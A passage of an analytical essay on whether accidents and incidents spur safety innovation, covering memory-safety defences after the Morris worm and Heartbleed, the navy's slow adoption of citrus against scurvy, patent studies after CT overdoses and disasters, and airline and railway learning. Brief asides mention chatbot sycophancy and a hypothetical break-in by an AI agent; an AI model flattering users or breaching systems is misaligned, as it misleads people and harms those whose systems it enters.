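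Later systems mostly lacked these protections. According to Karger and Schell, their designers wrongly assumed that small single-user computers needed less security. The Air Force stopped its own computer security work in August 1976, although the work was going well and had cost little. That year the National Bureau of Standards, the federal standards agency, complained that the same security flaws kept reappearing in different systems and gave manufacturers lists of specific flaws.

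### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. One of the four ways it entered computers was a buffer overflow in a program that gave out public information about users. GAO (1989) reports that the worm destroyed no files but overloaded the computers it entered, including those of most major American research centres. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers came from applying one university's estimated infection rate of 10 per cent to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who asked other users estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 were infected.

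Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs within two days, but a month later several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied any. One manufacturer told GAO that it needed about 12 versions of each repair for its different computers, and that sending a repair to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Intruders broke into more sites that November and December through another flaw, which Berkeley had repaired in October. At Mitre, one of these sites, staff had installed the repair on many computers but not on the one the intruders entered.

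In mid-November the Defense Department's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to pass on warnings and coordinate repairs. It had a central staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call, but no power to make anyone follow its advice. The worm therefore changed staffing and communication but did much less for the underlying defence. GAO found that the three main federal agencies in the field were doing a good deal of security research, but none specifically on viruses, a term GAO used to include worms. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* reported that by July 1989 security was stronger on many machines, but the network was still at risk. Nine of CERT's 13 advisories for 1998 still involved buffer overflows.

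### Compilers, operating systems and the worms of 2001

Cowan, Pu and colleagues argued in *StackGuard* (1998) that overflows were fairly easy to repair one at a time, but that attacks had continued for ten years. They changed a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, so that it placed a check value called a "canary" beside the return address. An overflow that reaches the address normally overwrites the canary first. The program checks the canary before it uses the address, and stops if the value has changed. The error is still there, but an attacker can usually only crash the program. Programmers only had to run their existing code through the new compiler.

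In a mailing-list message about *StackGuard*, Cowan (1997) acknowledged that the canary protected only the return address, though it stopped most of the attacks he could obtain. He was able to state this limit because he knew exactly how the method worked.

Other programmers revived or invented further defences. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala, 2026) gives 1997 as the date of the first Linux proposal to stop the processor running instructions from part of a program's data. It gives 2001 for address randomisation, in which the operating system moves parts of a program to new places in memory each time the program runs. If an attack has to guess the right one of 65,536 possible places, a worm that tries each of 100,000 computers once will succeed on only one or two. The paper gives 1999 for canaries, which is too late, since Cowan was already answering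 questions about his in December 1997.

The canary was a new method that followed an incident, so it gives some support to the development claim. But it came nine years after the worm, and something else may have prompted the work. Shostack + Friends' *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) suggests that secrecy had held back defences until a hacker known as Aleph One openly explained the technique, which he did in 1996. The timing fits, but the hazard itself was no secret, since the Air Force had cleared Anderson's report for public release and GAO had published a plain description of an overflow in 1989. Aleph One's instructions also made attacks easier, so programmers may have been responding to the attacks that followed.

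In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through an overflow in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many customers had not installed it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features, and the company stopped most work on Windows for several weeks to train programmers and review code. In August 2004 it released a large free update to Windows XP. The update used canaries in many parts of the system and, on newer processors, stopped parts of Windows from running data as instructions.

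These worms seem to have changed Microsoft's budgets and defaults more than its knowledge. Microsoft began selling a compiler with its own form of canary in February 2002, so engineers must have built it before Gates wrote to employees. The later decision to use it throughout much of Windows is easier to connect with the worms, though it may also have been a response to Blaster, a further worm that exploited a different Windows overflow in August 2003.

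Whether protections came by default mattered a great deal. Honeywell, which sold Multics, gave every customer the improved protections that followed the Air Force's tests, so application programmers had to write software that worked with them. Other manufacturers made theirs optional, and Karger and Schell say many application programmers did not know the option existed.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their connections. A computer could send OpenSSL a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. Someone who sent one word but claimed it was 64,000 characters long would get back the word plus tens of thousands of characters from the memory next to it, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Canaries did not help, because Heartbleed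 read the neighbouring memory without overwriting it.

*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) describes OpenSSL as almost moribund before the discovery of Heartbleed, although more than a billion mobile devices relied on it. The study used regression discontinuity analysis, which fits separate trends to the months before and after an event and measures any sudden change between them. By the end of 2016, programmers were making three times as many changes to the code each month and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The number of known vulnerabilities, taken alone, would have made the project seem to be getting worse.

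Large technology companies began paying for work on OpenSSL and similar projects within weeks of Heartbleed's discovery. This is good evidence that an incident changed budgets and staffing, because the project had been neglected for years and the change was sudden. One project is not enough to establish how much open-source software improved in general, and comparing OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed would also attribute to the bug the effects of anything else that happened at the same time.

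The money also paid for wider use of fuzzing, an existing method in which a computer feeds a program large numbers of random or damaged inputs and watches for failures. Fuzzing began as a student project at the University of Wisconsin in 1988, and the researchers published their first results in 1990. One of the two teams that discovered Heartbleed, at the Finnish company Codenomicon, found it while improving its own fuzzing tools. In December 2016 Google launched a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source code, which it has described as a response to Heartbleed. Chatbot developers were similarly slow to use existing tests for sycophancy.

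| Defence | Hazard described | Remedy first shown | Incidents | General use | What the incidents mainly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to run data as instructions | 1972 | Early 1970s | 1988, 2001 | From 2004 | Defaults |
| Canaries | 1972 | 1997 | 1988, 2001 | From 2004 | Defaults |
| Address randomisation | 1972 | 2001 | 1988, 2001 | About 2005 to 2007 | Defaults, less clearly |
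| Fuzzing of open-source code | 1972 | 1990 | 2014 | From 2016 | Budgets and staffing |
| Safer programming languages | 1972 | Early 1970s | 1988, 2001, 2014 | Not yet complete | Little that can be dated |

The dates for general use are approximate. *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (2019) reports that all major operating systems used canaries by then, but most stronger protections were still too slow to be practical. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) confirms that Linux systems now turn on address randomisation and non-executable data by default.

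Safer languages address the cause of the problem, but Windows and Linux still contain a great deal of C. Laramore and colleagues tested whether programmers could get the same safety by adding several protections to C. Two of the protections crashed when used together. In seven of nine tests, Rust, a newer language that prevents most memory errors, ran faster than the protected C. This weakens the old objection that safe languages are too slow, but switching would still mean rewriting millions of lines of working code.

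### Why useful methods spread slowly

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the American sociologist Everett Rogers argued that an innovation spreads faster if it has a clear advantage over what people already use, fits their existing practices, is simple, can be tried on a small scale and produces results that others can see.

Canaries did well on most of these points. They worked with existing code, and a programmer could try them on one program. They also protected the first company to use them, whereas early collision-warning equipment worked only if other aircraft carried it too. PL/I was a poor fit for existing code because using it meant rewriting programs. The benefit of all these defences was hard to see, because it is an attack that fails or never happens. An incident makes the benefit visible for a while, at least to organisations that can imagine the same thing happening to them.

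How much a defence helps also depends on how exposed a system is to attack. GAO reported about 200 computers listed in a network database in 1982 and more than 60,000 by early 1989. A manager who decided in 1982 that overflows were a minor risk might have been right, but the same decision could have been foolish by 1989, even if Morris had never written his worm.

### Scurvy

Sailors on long voyages often fell ill with scurvy, which causes bleeding gums, weakness and eventually death. We now know that it comes from a lack of vitamin C. In 1735, the army doctor Johann Kramer recommended that ships carry sauerkraut and that crews with scurvy hurry to Portugal for the juice of bitter oranges, according to *Scurvy*, a review in German. James Lind, a naval surgeon, tested citrus fruit on HMS Salisbury in 1747. *Real World Evidence Versus Randomised Controlled Trials* describes how he divided 12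 sick sailors into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment, such as cider, vinegar, sea water, or oranges and lemons. The two men who ate the fruit recovered within six days and began to nurse the others.

The trial was well designed but tiny. Even if the treatments had made no difference, the two fastest recoveries would have been in the same pair one time in 11, and in the pair given citrus, which sailors already had reason to favour, one time in 66. This was promising evidence, but a cautious admiral could reasonably have asked for a second trial.

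Fresh fruit also rots, so the navy needed something that would keep. Lind recommended a syrup made by slowly heating the juice, which destroyed much of its vitamin C. Nobody knew this, so a captain who tried the syrup could reasonably have concluded that citrus did not work. By the strict definition of a known remedy, Lind had therefore shown that fresh fruit cured scurvy in or near port, but not how to prevent the disease on a long voyage.

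Better evidence came from ships. Gillespie, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, asked for the navy to carry preserved lime or lemon juice, which he thought much healthier than malt or sauerkraut. He had used juice from a Dutch ship that the British captured in 1782 with more than 1,200 gallons aboard, and had found it almost as good as fresh. At one ounce per man per day, that cargo would have supplied a crew of 500 for about ten months, but a wartime navy of 100,000 men for only a day and a half. The juice was clearly practical for one ship, though supplying a whole fleet required large, regular purchases.

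The navy agreed to issue lemon juice generally in 1795, but what finally persuaded it is unclear. Britain had been at war with France since 1793 and could not easily spare sick sailors. HMS Suffolk had sailed to India with a daily ration of lemon juice and little scurvy. Gilbert Blane, a doctor who had long argued for citrus, had joined the board responsible for sailors' health. Scurvy had also broken out at home. Trotter, then Physician to the Fleet, recalled in *On Scurvy* (1816) that the disease appeared on every ship on the home station during a severe winter in the 1790s. Because all four causes acted within a couple of years, the decision cannot be attributed to the outbreak alone.

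Scurvy then became rare in the navy, but doctors still did not know why the juice worked. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* attributes another century of dispute to this. People could not explain why juice lost its effect after boiling or contact with copper, or why lemons worked better than limes. In 1859, *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* praised a ship's surgeon whose crew had spent two and three-quarter years in the Arctic without scurvy. It credited dry decks, clean bilges, flannel clothing, sea bathing and cheerfulness.

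In the 1860s the navy changed from Mediterranean lemons to limes from Britain's Caribbean colonies. The two juices seemed equally sour, and many people used the words "lemon" and "lime" interchangeably, but lime juice contained much less vitamin C. For years hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors got fresh food in port. Then a British Arctic expedition that left in 1875 carried lime juice and suffered badly from scurvy, and some doctors began to doubt the remedy. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), published in a medical journal, described belief in the remedy as "an article of medical faith".

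The navy had a remedy for scurvy but did not understand why it worked, so it could not tell which properties mattered. Acidity, for example, was easy to check but irrelevant. In 1907, two Norwegian researchers found that guinea pigs get scurvy, which let scientists test one food after another much more easily. Chemists identified vitamin C in the early 1930s. Cowan, by contrast, could list the attacks his canary would miss before most people had tried it. AI developers who retrain a model without finding out why it misbehaved may be closer to the navy's position than to Cowan's.

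### Incidents, exposure and cost

An organisation that weighs costs and benefits will adopt a defence when p × L > C, where p is the yearly chance of an attack that the defence would stop, L is the loss from that attack and C is the yearly cost of the defence. If L is $10,000 and C is $20, the defence is worth buying when p is above 0.2 per cent. A company that puts p at 0.1 per cent will refuse it. The company may change its mind because p has risen to 0.3 per cent as more computers joined the network, because faster processors have cut C to $5, or because a worm has made its managers realise that p was 0.3 per cent all along. Adoption would rise in the same way in all three cases, but only in the last would it rise because an incident changed people's judgment.

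It is hard to tell whether the worms led Microsoft to adopt non-executable data in 2004. Processors for ordinary PCs had long offered a clumsy way to do it, which operating systems rarely used, but a convenient one arrived in 2003 and 2004. Microsoft might have adopted it then without any worms. Microsoft's adoption of canaries is better evidence that the worms had an influence, because canaries needed no new processor. Even so, the number of computers on the internet was growing quickly, and that alone could have persuaded Microsoft to adopt canaries a few years later.

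The Morris worm shows that a famous incident may do little to spread a remedy. A defence that would have stopped its overflow attack had existed for more than 15 years before the worm, and took roughly as long after it to become common.

Heartbleed gives the clearest sign of a causal effect, since neither exposure nor the price of testing changed suddenly in April 2014. A better test would compare OpenSSL with projects that were equally neglected and equally important but had no famous flaw. If their funding and testing improved at the same pace, rising use or cheaper computing would be the more likely explanation. If they improved only after famous flaws of their own, the evidence that incidents cause such improvements would be much stronger.

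## Patents and research output after accidents and crises

Economists have studied some medical accidents and natural disasters using the kind of comparison that OpenSSL's case lacks, mostly by counting patents. A patent application gives the invention's purpose, the inventor's name and the date, so researchers can check whether inventors turned to addressing a hazard after it hurt people.

### Difference-in-differences

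The best-known method for such comparisons is difference-in-differences. A researcher measures the change in a group that an event affected and subtracts the change over the same years in a group that it did not affect. Suppose that after a widely reported brake failure, car makers' patents on brakes rose from 10 to 18 a year, while their patents on lights rose from 12 to 15. The researcher would subtract the increase of three from the increase of eight and attribute five extra patents a year to the failure, instead of the eight that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

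This calculation assumes that without the failure, patents on brakes would also have risen by three. Nobody can observe that, but it is easier to believe if patents in the two groups rose and fell together for years beforehand. The calculation also assumes that the failure did not affect patents on lights. If car makers moved engineers from lights to brakes, there would be fewer patents on lights than otherwise, and the estimate would be too high.

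### The CT scanner overdoses

A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes X-rays from many angles, and its software combines them into cross-sections of the body. On 8 October 2009 the FDA warned American hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had mistakenly given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had caused the error about a year earlier by changing a scanner's settings. Over the next two years the New York Times published more than 20 articles on the risks of medical radiation.

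Galasso and Luo (2019) used these events in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* to test whether fear of a product changes what companies invent. Fear clearly increased. In a 2002 survey, only 9 per cent of emergency doctors believed that CT scans raise the lifetime risk of cancer, while in a 2012 survey almost all the doctors who responded knew that a head scan might. The law changed much less. The FDA found that the manufacturers had broken no rules, and a bill to require certification for machine operators never passed, despite having 134 sponsors in Congress. The case is a fairly clean test of the effect of demand because there was little new regulation to confuse the result.

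The American patent office sorts patents on radiation diagnosis into 140 subclasses. Galasso and Luo identified eight that dealt with reducing radiation risk, for example by shielding the patient or controlling exposure, and used the other 132 as the comparison group. From 2010 to 2015, each safety subclass gained 1.78 patents a year relative to the comparison group. If the gap between the groups had stayed the same as in 2005–09, a safety subclass would have averaged 1.63 patents a year. The increase was therefore

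1.78 ÷ 1.63 ≈ 1.09

or roughly 110 per cent, from 1.63 patents a year to about 3.4. The two groups had followed similar trends before the accidents. Afterwards the gap between them widened gradually, and it was not statistically clear until 2013.

The percentage is large partly because the starting number was small. The whole effect is about 85 patents across eight subclasses and six years (1.78 × 8 × 6). The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 3.4 extra patents per subclass per year, or an increase of 12 per cent to just over 200 per cent.

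Another weakness is that organisations active in both groups of patents held 87 per cent of the safety patents, and they may have moved engineers from image quality to safety. Galasso and Luo therefore compared the safety patents with those for diagnostic devices that emit no radiation, such as ultrasound machines, and then with those for medical implants, such as pacemakers, which have little in common with scanners. The estimated increase fell to between 56 and 87 per cent. In the strictest version, they dropped every organisation that held patents in both safety and implants, which removed more than half of the safety patents, and the increase was 36 per cent. A rise of between a third and a doubling is a safer summary than the headline figure.

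Companies also brought more products to market. Manufacturers must notify the FDA before they sell a new scanner, and notifications for diagnostic devices that emit radiation rose by about 30 per cent relative to other devices, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Nearly all of the rise came from products whose summaries mentioned "dose". Companies could have added that word because of the scandal, but that alone would not have increased the total number of notifications.

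The five largest manufacturers increased their safety patents by 280 per cent and smaller organisations by 110 per cent. Siemens and Philips responded too, although their scanners had not been involved in the overdoses. Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict that companies with the most relevant knowledge respond most strongly. But the largest companies also had the biggest budgets and sales forces, so their larger increase could be due to size rather than knowledge. The accidents do not seem to have hurt the big manufacturers, whose share of the American market grew between 2011 and 2013.

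### A method from the 1970s

Some of the changes to scanners after 2009 were simple and took little research. Manufacturers added dose displays, alerts for unusually high settings and software to record each patient's dose, all aimed directly at the error in Los Angeles. The head of Cedars-Sinai had asked the FDA for displays and alerts right after the overdoses became public, and the industry association published a standard for dose checks in October 2010.

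A more ambitious change was to how the software builds a picture. For over 30 years, nearly all scanners had used filtered back projection, which spreads each X-ray measurement back along the line it came from and filters out the resulting blur. This method is fast because it needs only one pass. But a low dose of X-rays gives noisy measurements, and the noise carries over into the picture, so doctors who wanted a sharper image had to use more radiation.

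The alternative, iterative reconstruction, starts with a guess and keeps correcting it. For example, a slice of the body might be a square of four cells, with densities of 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The scanner can measure only the totals along lines, which are 3 and 7 for the rows and 4 and 6 for the columns. If the software starts by guessing 2.5 for every cell, each row adds up to 5, so it lowers both top cells by 1 and raises both bottom cells by 1. The rows are now right, but each column adds up to 5, so it lowers the left cells by 0.5 and raises the right cells by 0.5. This gives the correct densities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A real picture has hundreds of thousands of cells, so the software needs far more arithmetic, but it can allow for noise in the measurements and produce a usable picture from much less radiation.

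Researchers introduced iterative reconstruction when CT was invented in the 1970s, but it took about 45 minutes to produce a single slice, compared with 30 seconds for the simpler method. Manufacturers put it aside until the overdoses, then invested in it heavily. VoxEU's *Risk-mitigating technologies*, a summary by the same economists, puts the reduction in dose at 80 to 90 per cent. Among the CT products that companies submitted to the FDA after 2010, 38 of the 66 with an iterative option mentioned dose reduction in their summaries, compared with none of the 118 without one.

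Early versions of the new software were still slow, and their pictures looked so smooth and artificial that radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. One person in the industry told Galasso and Luo that manufacturers had always worked on reducing the dose, but that before the accidents doctors mainly wanted to "see more stuff". The accidents made customers willing to accept a worse picture in exchange for less radiation.

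This is good evidence for the selection claim. GE and Siemens included iterative reconstruction in products they submitted in 2010, which they could hardly have done if they had begun work after October 2009. The 1970s version worked but was useless in a busy hospital, so whether the method was already a known remedy depends on how practical a remedy has to be. Computers had also become much faster, which might have revived the method within a few years anyway. It would not have prevented the Los Angeles accident, which was caused by a wrong setting, but it addressed the wider fear of radiation that the accident had stirred up.

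### When fear leads to more research

Galasso and Luo also built a model of how fear affects invention, in which each possible product has a level of quality, such as image sharpness, and a level of risk. Only some combinations of the two are scientifically possible. When buyers become more afraid, safer products become more profitable and riskier ones less so. Companies therefore start some safety projects that would have been unprofitable before and drop some risky projects that would have been profitable.

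After an accident, the share of research that goes to safety rises, but total research may not. Suppose a company has ten projects and drops three because buyers now consider those products too dangerous. It ends up with 12 projects if existing knowledge makes five new safety projects feasible, but only eight if it makes one feasible. According to the model, the total is likely to rise only if existing products are much less safe than current science could make them. If products are already about as safe as anyone knows how to make them, buyers' fear mostly reduces research.

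The prediction makes the selection claim more precise by separating the direction of research, which an accident can change, from the amount, which depends on what researchers already know. The CT case fits the prediction but cannot test it, because safer scanners were clearly feasible. A proper test would compare accidents in several industries, some where safer designs were feasible and some where they were not. The model would be wrong if total research regularly grew after accidents in industries where no safer design was feasible.

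### Earthquakes, floods and hurricanes

Natural disasters provide many more cases. *Necessity as the Mother of Invention* (Miao and Popp, 2013) studied up to 30 countries over about 25 years and matched each kind of disaster with the technologies that protect against it. An extra 1,000 earthquake deaths raised patents on earthquake-resistant buildings by about 19 to 24 per cent over that year and the next five. An extra 1,000 flood deaths raised patents on flood control by 88 per cent. Each extra billion dollars of drought damage raised patents on drought-resistant crops by about 20 per cent.

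Deaths are an imperfect measure because a country that has already invested in protection loses fewer people in the same earthquake. Miao and Popp therefore repeated some of their estimates using only the part of the damage explained by natural factors, such as an earthquake's magnitude, and got similar results for earthquakes. Rainfall predicted flood deaths too poorly for them to do the same for floods, so the 88 per cent figure is less reliable.

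They also measured each country's existing knowledge of each technology. Their measure adds up past patents but counts older ones for less:

knowledge this year = this year's patents + 0.85 × last year's knowledge

A country's knowledge is measured by its past patents, discounted by 15 per cent a year, so a hundred patents count as 85 after one year and about 44 after five. In theory, this knowledge could increase invention by giving inventors something to build on, or reduce it because a country that is already well protected has less need for new methods. For floods, the first effect was stronger, since a country with 10 per cent more knowledge six years earlier filed about 2.5 per cent more flood-control patents. This again suggests that a disaster leads to more invention where there is already a research base. However, a country may have many past patents because it has long employed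 many flood engineers, who would keep filing patents whether or not the old ones helped them.

Disasters abroad had a much weaker effect. Foreign floods and droughts led to slightly more patents at home, but patents on earthquake-resistant buildings fell after deadly earthquakes in other countries. Miao and Popp suggest that inventors in this field respond mainly to domestic demand and building codes, though they cannot rule out some other cause.

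*Creatively Destructive Hurricanes* (Noy and Strobl, 2022) matched estimates of hurricane wind damage in 3,084 US counties with patents filed by local inventors from 1900 to 2017. About three years after an average damaging storm, local patents that mentioned hurricanes rose by 5 to 7 per cent, but the rise soon disappeared. Patents of all kinds fell, and 17 years after the storm they were still 5.1 per cent below the level expected without it.

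The average county filed about 25 patents a year, but only one on hurricanes every 20 years. A fall of 5.1 per cent in the total is about 1.3 patents a year, while a rise of 7 per cent in hurricane patents is one extra patent in nearly 300 years. Noy and Strobl suggest that the total fell because people became less willing to take risks, damage to facilities interrupted research and better-off residents moved away. If inventors who moved went on inventing elsewhere, the national loss was smaller than the counties' combined losses, but a study of counties cannot show how much of the research moved.

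In *Inventors' Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation*, Keding and Ritterrath (2025) linked the home addresses of French and German inventors to disasters between 1994 and 2014. One more disaster led to 8.2 per cent more green patents, meaning patents on ways to limit climate change or adapt to it. They found no significant change in other patenting and no sign of a large effect on inventors in neighbouring regions.

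Most of these inventors did not work on protection from the kind of disaster they had lived through. Patents on reducing emissions rose by 8.4 per cent, while patents on adapting to climate change rose by 4.4 per cent. In a separate survey of German companies, staff in disaster-hit areas were more likely to cite expected demand for green products and expected regulation as reasons for their work. The effect was stronger in markets that already had more green products, where inventors had more knowledge to use. So a disaster can turn people towards a broad problem without producing a remedy for the harm they suffered. Similarly, a break-in by an AI agent could lead to more research on AI safety in general but little on securing agents.

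### Cancelled reactors

In *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?*, Berthélemy (2012) found that political reactions to accidents can reduce invention. He counted about 8,000 patent applications in 12 countries from 1974 to 2008, a period that included the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Those countries cancelled 51 of the 237 reactors they began to build, and 41 of the cancellations were in the United States. The more capacity a country cancelled in a year, the fewer reactor patents its inventors filed.

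He estimated an elasticity of −0.056, which means that 10 per cent more cancelled capacity went with about 0.5 per cent fewer patents. That sounds trivial, but most countries cancelled nothing in most years, so the important change is from nothing to something. Berthélemy used the logarithm of one plus the cancelled capacity in megawatts. For a country that goes from no cancellations to cancelling one reactor of 1,000 megawatts, his equation gives

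1,001^−0.056 ≈ 0.68

or about a third fewer patents. This figure should not be taken too literally, because it would be quite different if he had measured capacity in gigawatts. It does show that the effect could have been substantial.

Cancellations are also an imperfect measure of the effect of accidents, because electricity companies cancelled some reactors when building costs had risen or demand for power had grown more slowly than expected. Reactor patents reached 371 in 1984, five years after Three Mile Island, and only then began a long decline to 82 in 2005. Public research spending fell over much of the same period.

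Countries where regulators inspected reactors more often had more patents, while countries where they more often shut reactors down for breaking safety rules had fewer. Berthélemy suspects that operators who broke the rules were short of money and so had less to spend on research. When he gave more weight to frequently cited patents, the apparent benefit of inspections disappeared.

### Why the results point in different directions

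The studies disagree less than it first appears, because they did not all count the same thing.

| Study | Event | Patents counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galasso and Luo | CT overdoses | Radiation safety | Up by about 110 per cent, less with other comparison groups |
| Miao and Popp | Earthquakes, floods, droughts | Protection against the same disaster | Up |
| Keding and Ritterrath | Disasters near inventors' homes | Green technology | Up by 8.2 per cent |
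| Noy and Strobl | Hurricanes | Hurricane protection | Up by 5 to 7 per cent, briefly |
| Noy and Strobl | Hurricanes | All local patents | Down by 5.1 per cent after 17 years |
| Berthélemy | Reactor cancellations | All reactor technology | Down |

Patents on the hazard itself, or on a problem people associate with it, increased. Declines appear only in counts of all patents in a damaged place or a shrinking industry. Patents on a hazard can increase while the total falls. Berthélemy did not count safety patents separately, so safety could have taken a growing share of nuclear research even while the total fell.

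Research after an accident also depends on whether anyone still wants to buy the product. After the overdoses, doctors ordered about 20 per cent fewer high-radiation scans than expected from the trend for other scans, but hospitals became more likely to replace their CT scanners, because they still needed them and wanted safer ones. In countries that had stopped building nuclear reactors, there was no market for safer reactor designs.

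A shortage of materials can also reduce innovation. VoxEU describes an earlier study by Galasso and Luo in which companies that sold materials for medical implants suddenly faced a much higher risk of lawsuits. They restricted sales to implant makers, and innovation in implants fell even though the implant makers still had customers.

These findings suggest that a halt may allow time for research while reducing the incentive to do it. If a government banned AI agents after a serious incident, developers would lose much of their reason to pay for research on making agents safe. They would keep that reason if the halt ended once they met a stated standard, as long as they had some idea how to meet it.

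### Research in a crisis

Governments sometimes respond to a crisis by funding research on a scale that no company would attempt. If demand can produce knowledge quickly, it should do so in these cases.

No Covid-19 vaccine existed when the pandemic began, but regulators approved the first ones before the end of 2020. In *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, a review of research on three crises, Clancy points out that the successful vaccines relied on decades of fundamental research. Governments had paid for much of that research. The pandemic gave companies and governments a reason to turn it into a product, though some had started before Covid-19 appeared.

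The number of clinical trials also rose sharply in 2020, but most of the new trials tested existing drugs that doctors already knew to be safe, and most of these drugs did not work against Covid-19. The vaccines that succeeded were not strictly known remedies, because they had to be developed after the crisis began. These results count against a simple version of the selection claim. The vaccines' success supports the development claim, but only for a field with an unusually deep research base. Vaccine researchers also had an advantage that is rare in safety work, since the disease was so common that a trial could show within months whether a vaccine prevented it.

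In the Second World War, radar and the atomic bomb also relied on scientific discoveries from before the war. The German scientists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States used the bomb in 1945. Seven years is very fast for an unproven technology, but no amount of money could have produced the bomb if physicists had not known about fission. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat reviewed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American agency that ran much of this research. They conclude, in a passage that Clancy quotes, that "the time for basic research is before a crisis".

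American aircraft factories show how much people can achieve in an emergency with existing methods. In 1940 President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 aircraft for the war, which some leading economists considered impossible. The factories later built about 100,000 in a single year. From 1943 output kept rising even though the number of workers and machines had almost stopped growing. The economist Ethan Ilzetzki found that factories already close to full capacity improved the most, largely by adopting production lines and other techniques already proven in other industries.

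A crisis can also end before research produces results. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, Americans began trying to use energy more efficiently, but the gains came slowly, many of them after prices had fallen again. If public interest in a hazard fades within two or three years, as the rise in hurricane patents did, research that takes ten years will need someone to keep funding it.

### What patents miss

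Patents are a convenient measure of safety research because governments have long recorded them, but much safety work never produces one. Checklists, training and industry standards can prevent harm without being patentable. Some of the first changes to CT scanners reached the market too quickly to have come from newly patented inventions, and Galasso and Luo found them only because they also had FDA records. Companies may also prefer to keep a method secret, and governments have kept some nuclear patents secret for years. Patents would be an even worse measure of AI safety research, because researchers often publish their methods freely or use them inside a company without describing them.

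Counting patents also gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one. Researchers try to correct for this by counting how often later patents cite each one. When Berthélemy did this, public research spending had a clearly larger effect than in the plain count, so it seems to have increased both the number and the value of inventions. But citations show only that later inventors built on a patent, or at least had to mention it. Neither Miao and Popp nor Noy and Strobl measured whether the newly patented inventions saved lives.

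Some useful research produces no invention. For example, the Franklin Institute disproved the hydrogen theory of boiler explosions, but this produced nothing to patent. Doctors also learned from the failed Covid-19 trials which drugs not to use.

Abandoned research is the hardest to detect, because a company that drops a project after an accident files no document saying so and never applies for the patents it otherwise would have. Researchers can estimate the loss only by comparison with a group the accident did not affect, and such a group may not exist when an accident frightens a whole industry worldwide.

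## What organisations learn from accidents and near misses

Effective safety work should reduce accidents even if it never leads to a patent, so some researchers have looked at safety records to see whether organisations that have had accidents go on to have fewer.

### Accidents with varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser safety events between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and turbulence, and measured how varied the causes were:

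variety = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of an event's causes in each category. An event with a single cause scores 0. An event with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

The airlines averaged about four events per 100,000 departures. An airline's rate was 0.88 lower when the causes within its individual events over the previous three years were one standard deviation more varied. The same increase in variety across all of an airline's events was associated with a rate 1.66 lower, about two-fifths of the average.

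An airline executive gave an example of how considering different accidents together might help an organisation learn. A pilot caused an accident by taking off without removing ice from the aircraft. Within a year, mechanics at the same airline forgot to replace covers on two engines, and both engines lost their oil in flight. The airline could have blamed the pilot and the mechanics separately, but by considering the two accidents together, it realised that its pressure on staff to leave on time had contributed to both.

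Variety across events mainly benefited airlines with simple fleets, such as Southwest, which flew only one type of aircraft. The largest airlines improved as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because of shared lessons, better technology or new rules.

Variety is also hard to separate from the number of accidents, because an airline with more accidents has more chances for their causes to differ. The correlation between the two was 0.82. Once Haunschild and Sullivan added variety across events to their model, the number of past events no longer had a statistically clear effect. Some of the apparent benefit of varied accidents may come from having had more of them.

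### Rockets and railways

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, used orbital launches from 1957 to 2004 to estimate how an organisation's chance of a failed launch changed with its number of past successes and failures. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and those lessons faded more slowly. One likely reason is that people investigate failures much more thoroughly. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Madsen and Desai also found that an organisation's earlier experience affected how well it learned, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts.

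The largest American freight railways seem to have benefited less from their own experience of accidents, and more from that of other railways, when their accident rate was far from their "aspiration level", the rate they treated as their benchmark. Baum and Dahlin (2007) report this in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, which measured the cost of the railways' accidents from 1975 to 2001.

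*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study of the same industry and years, found that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own. They learned these lessons largely through outside investigators' recommendations and through regulation. This suggests that an industry learns more from an accident if an independent body such as the NTSB already exists to investigate it. A railway that improved by following the board's advice was also using knowledge that others had worked out.

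### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to make reactors safer. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) tested whether the plants had fewer unplanned shutdowns afterwards. Most of these shutdowns begin with a "scram", in which control rods drop rapidly into the reactor core to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram is a safety measure, but at high power it puts great strain on equipment and can cause further failures.

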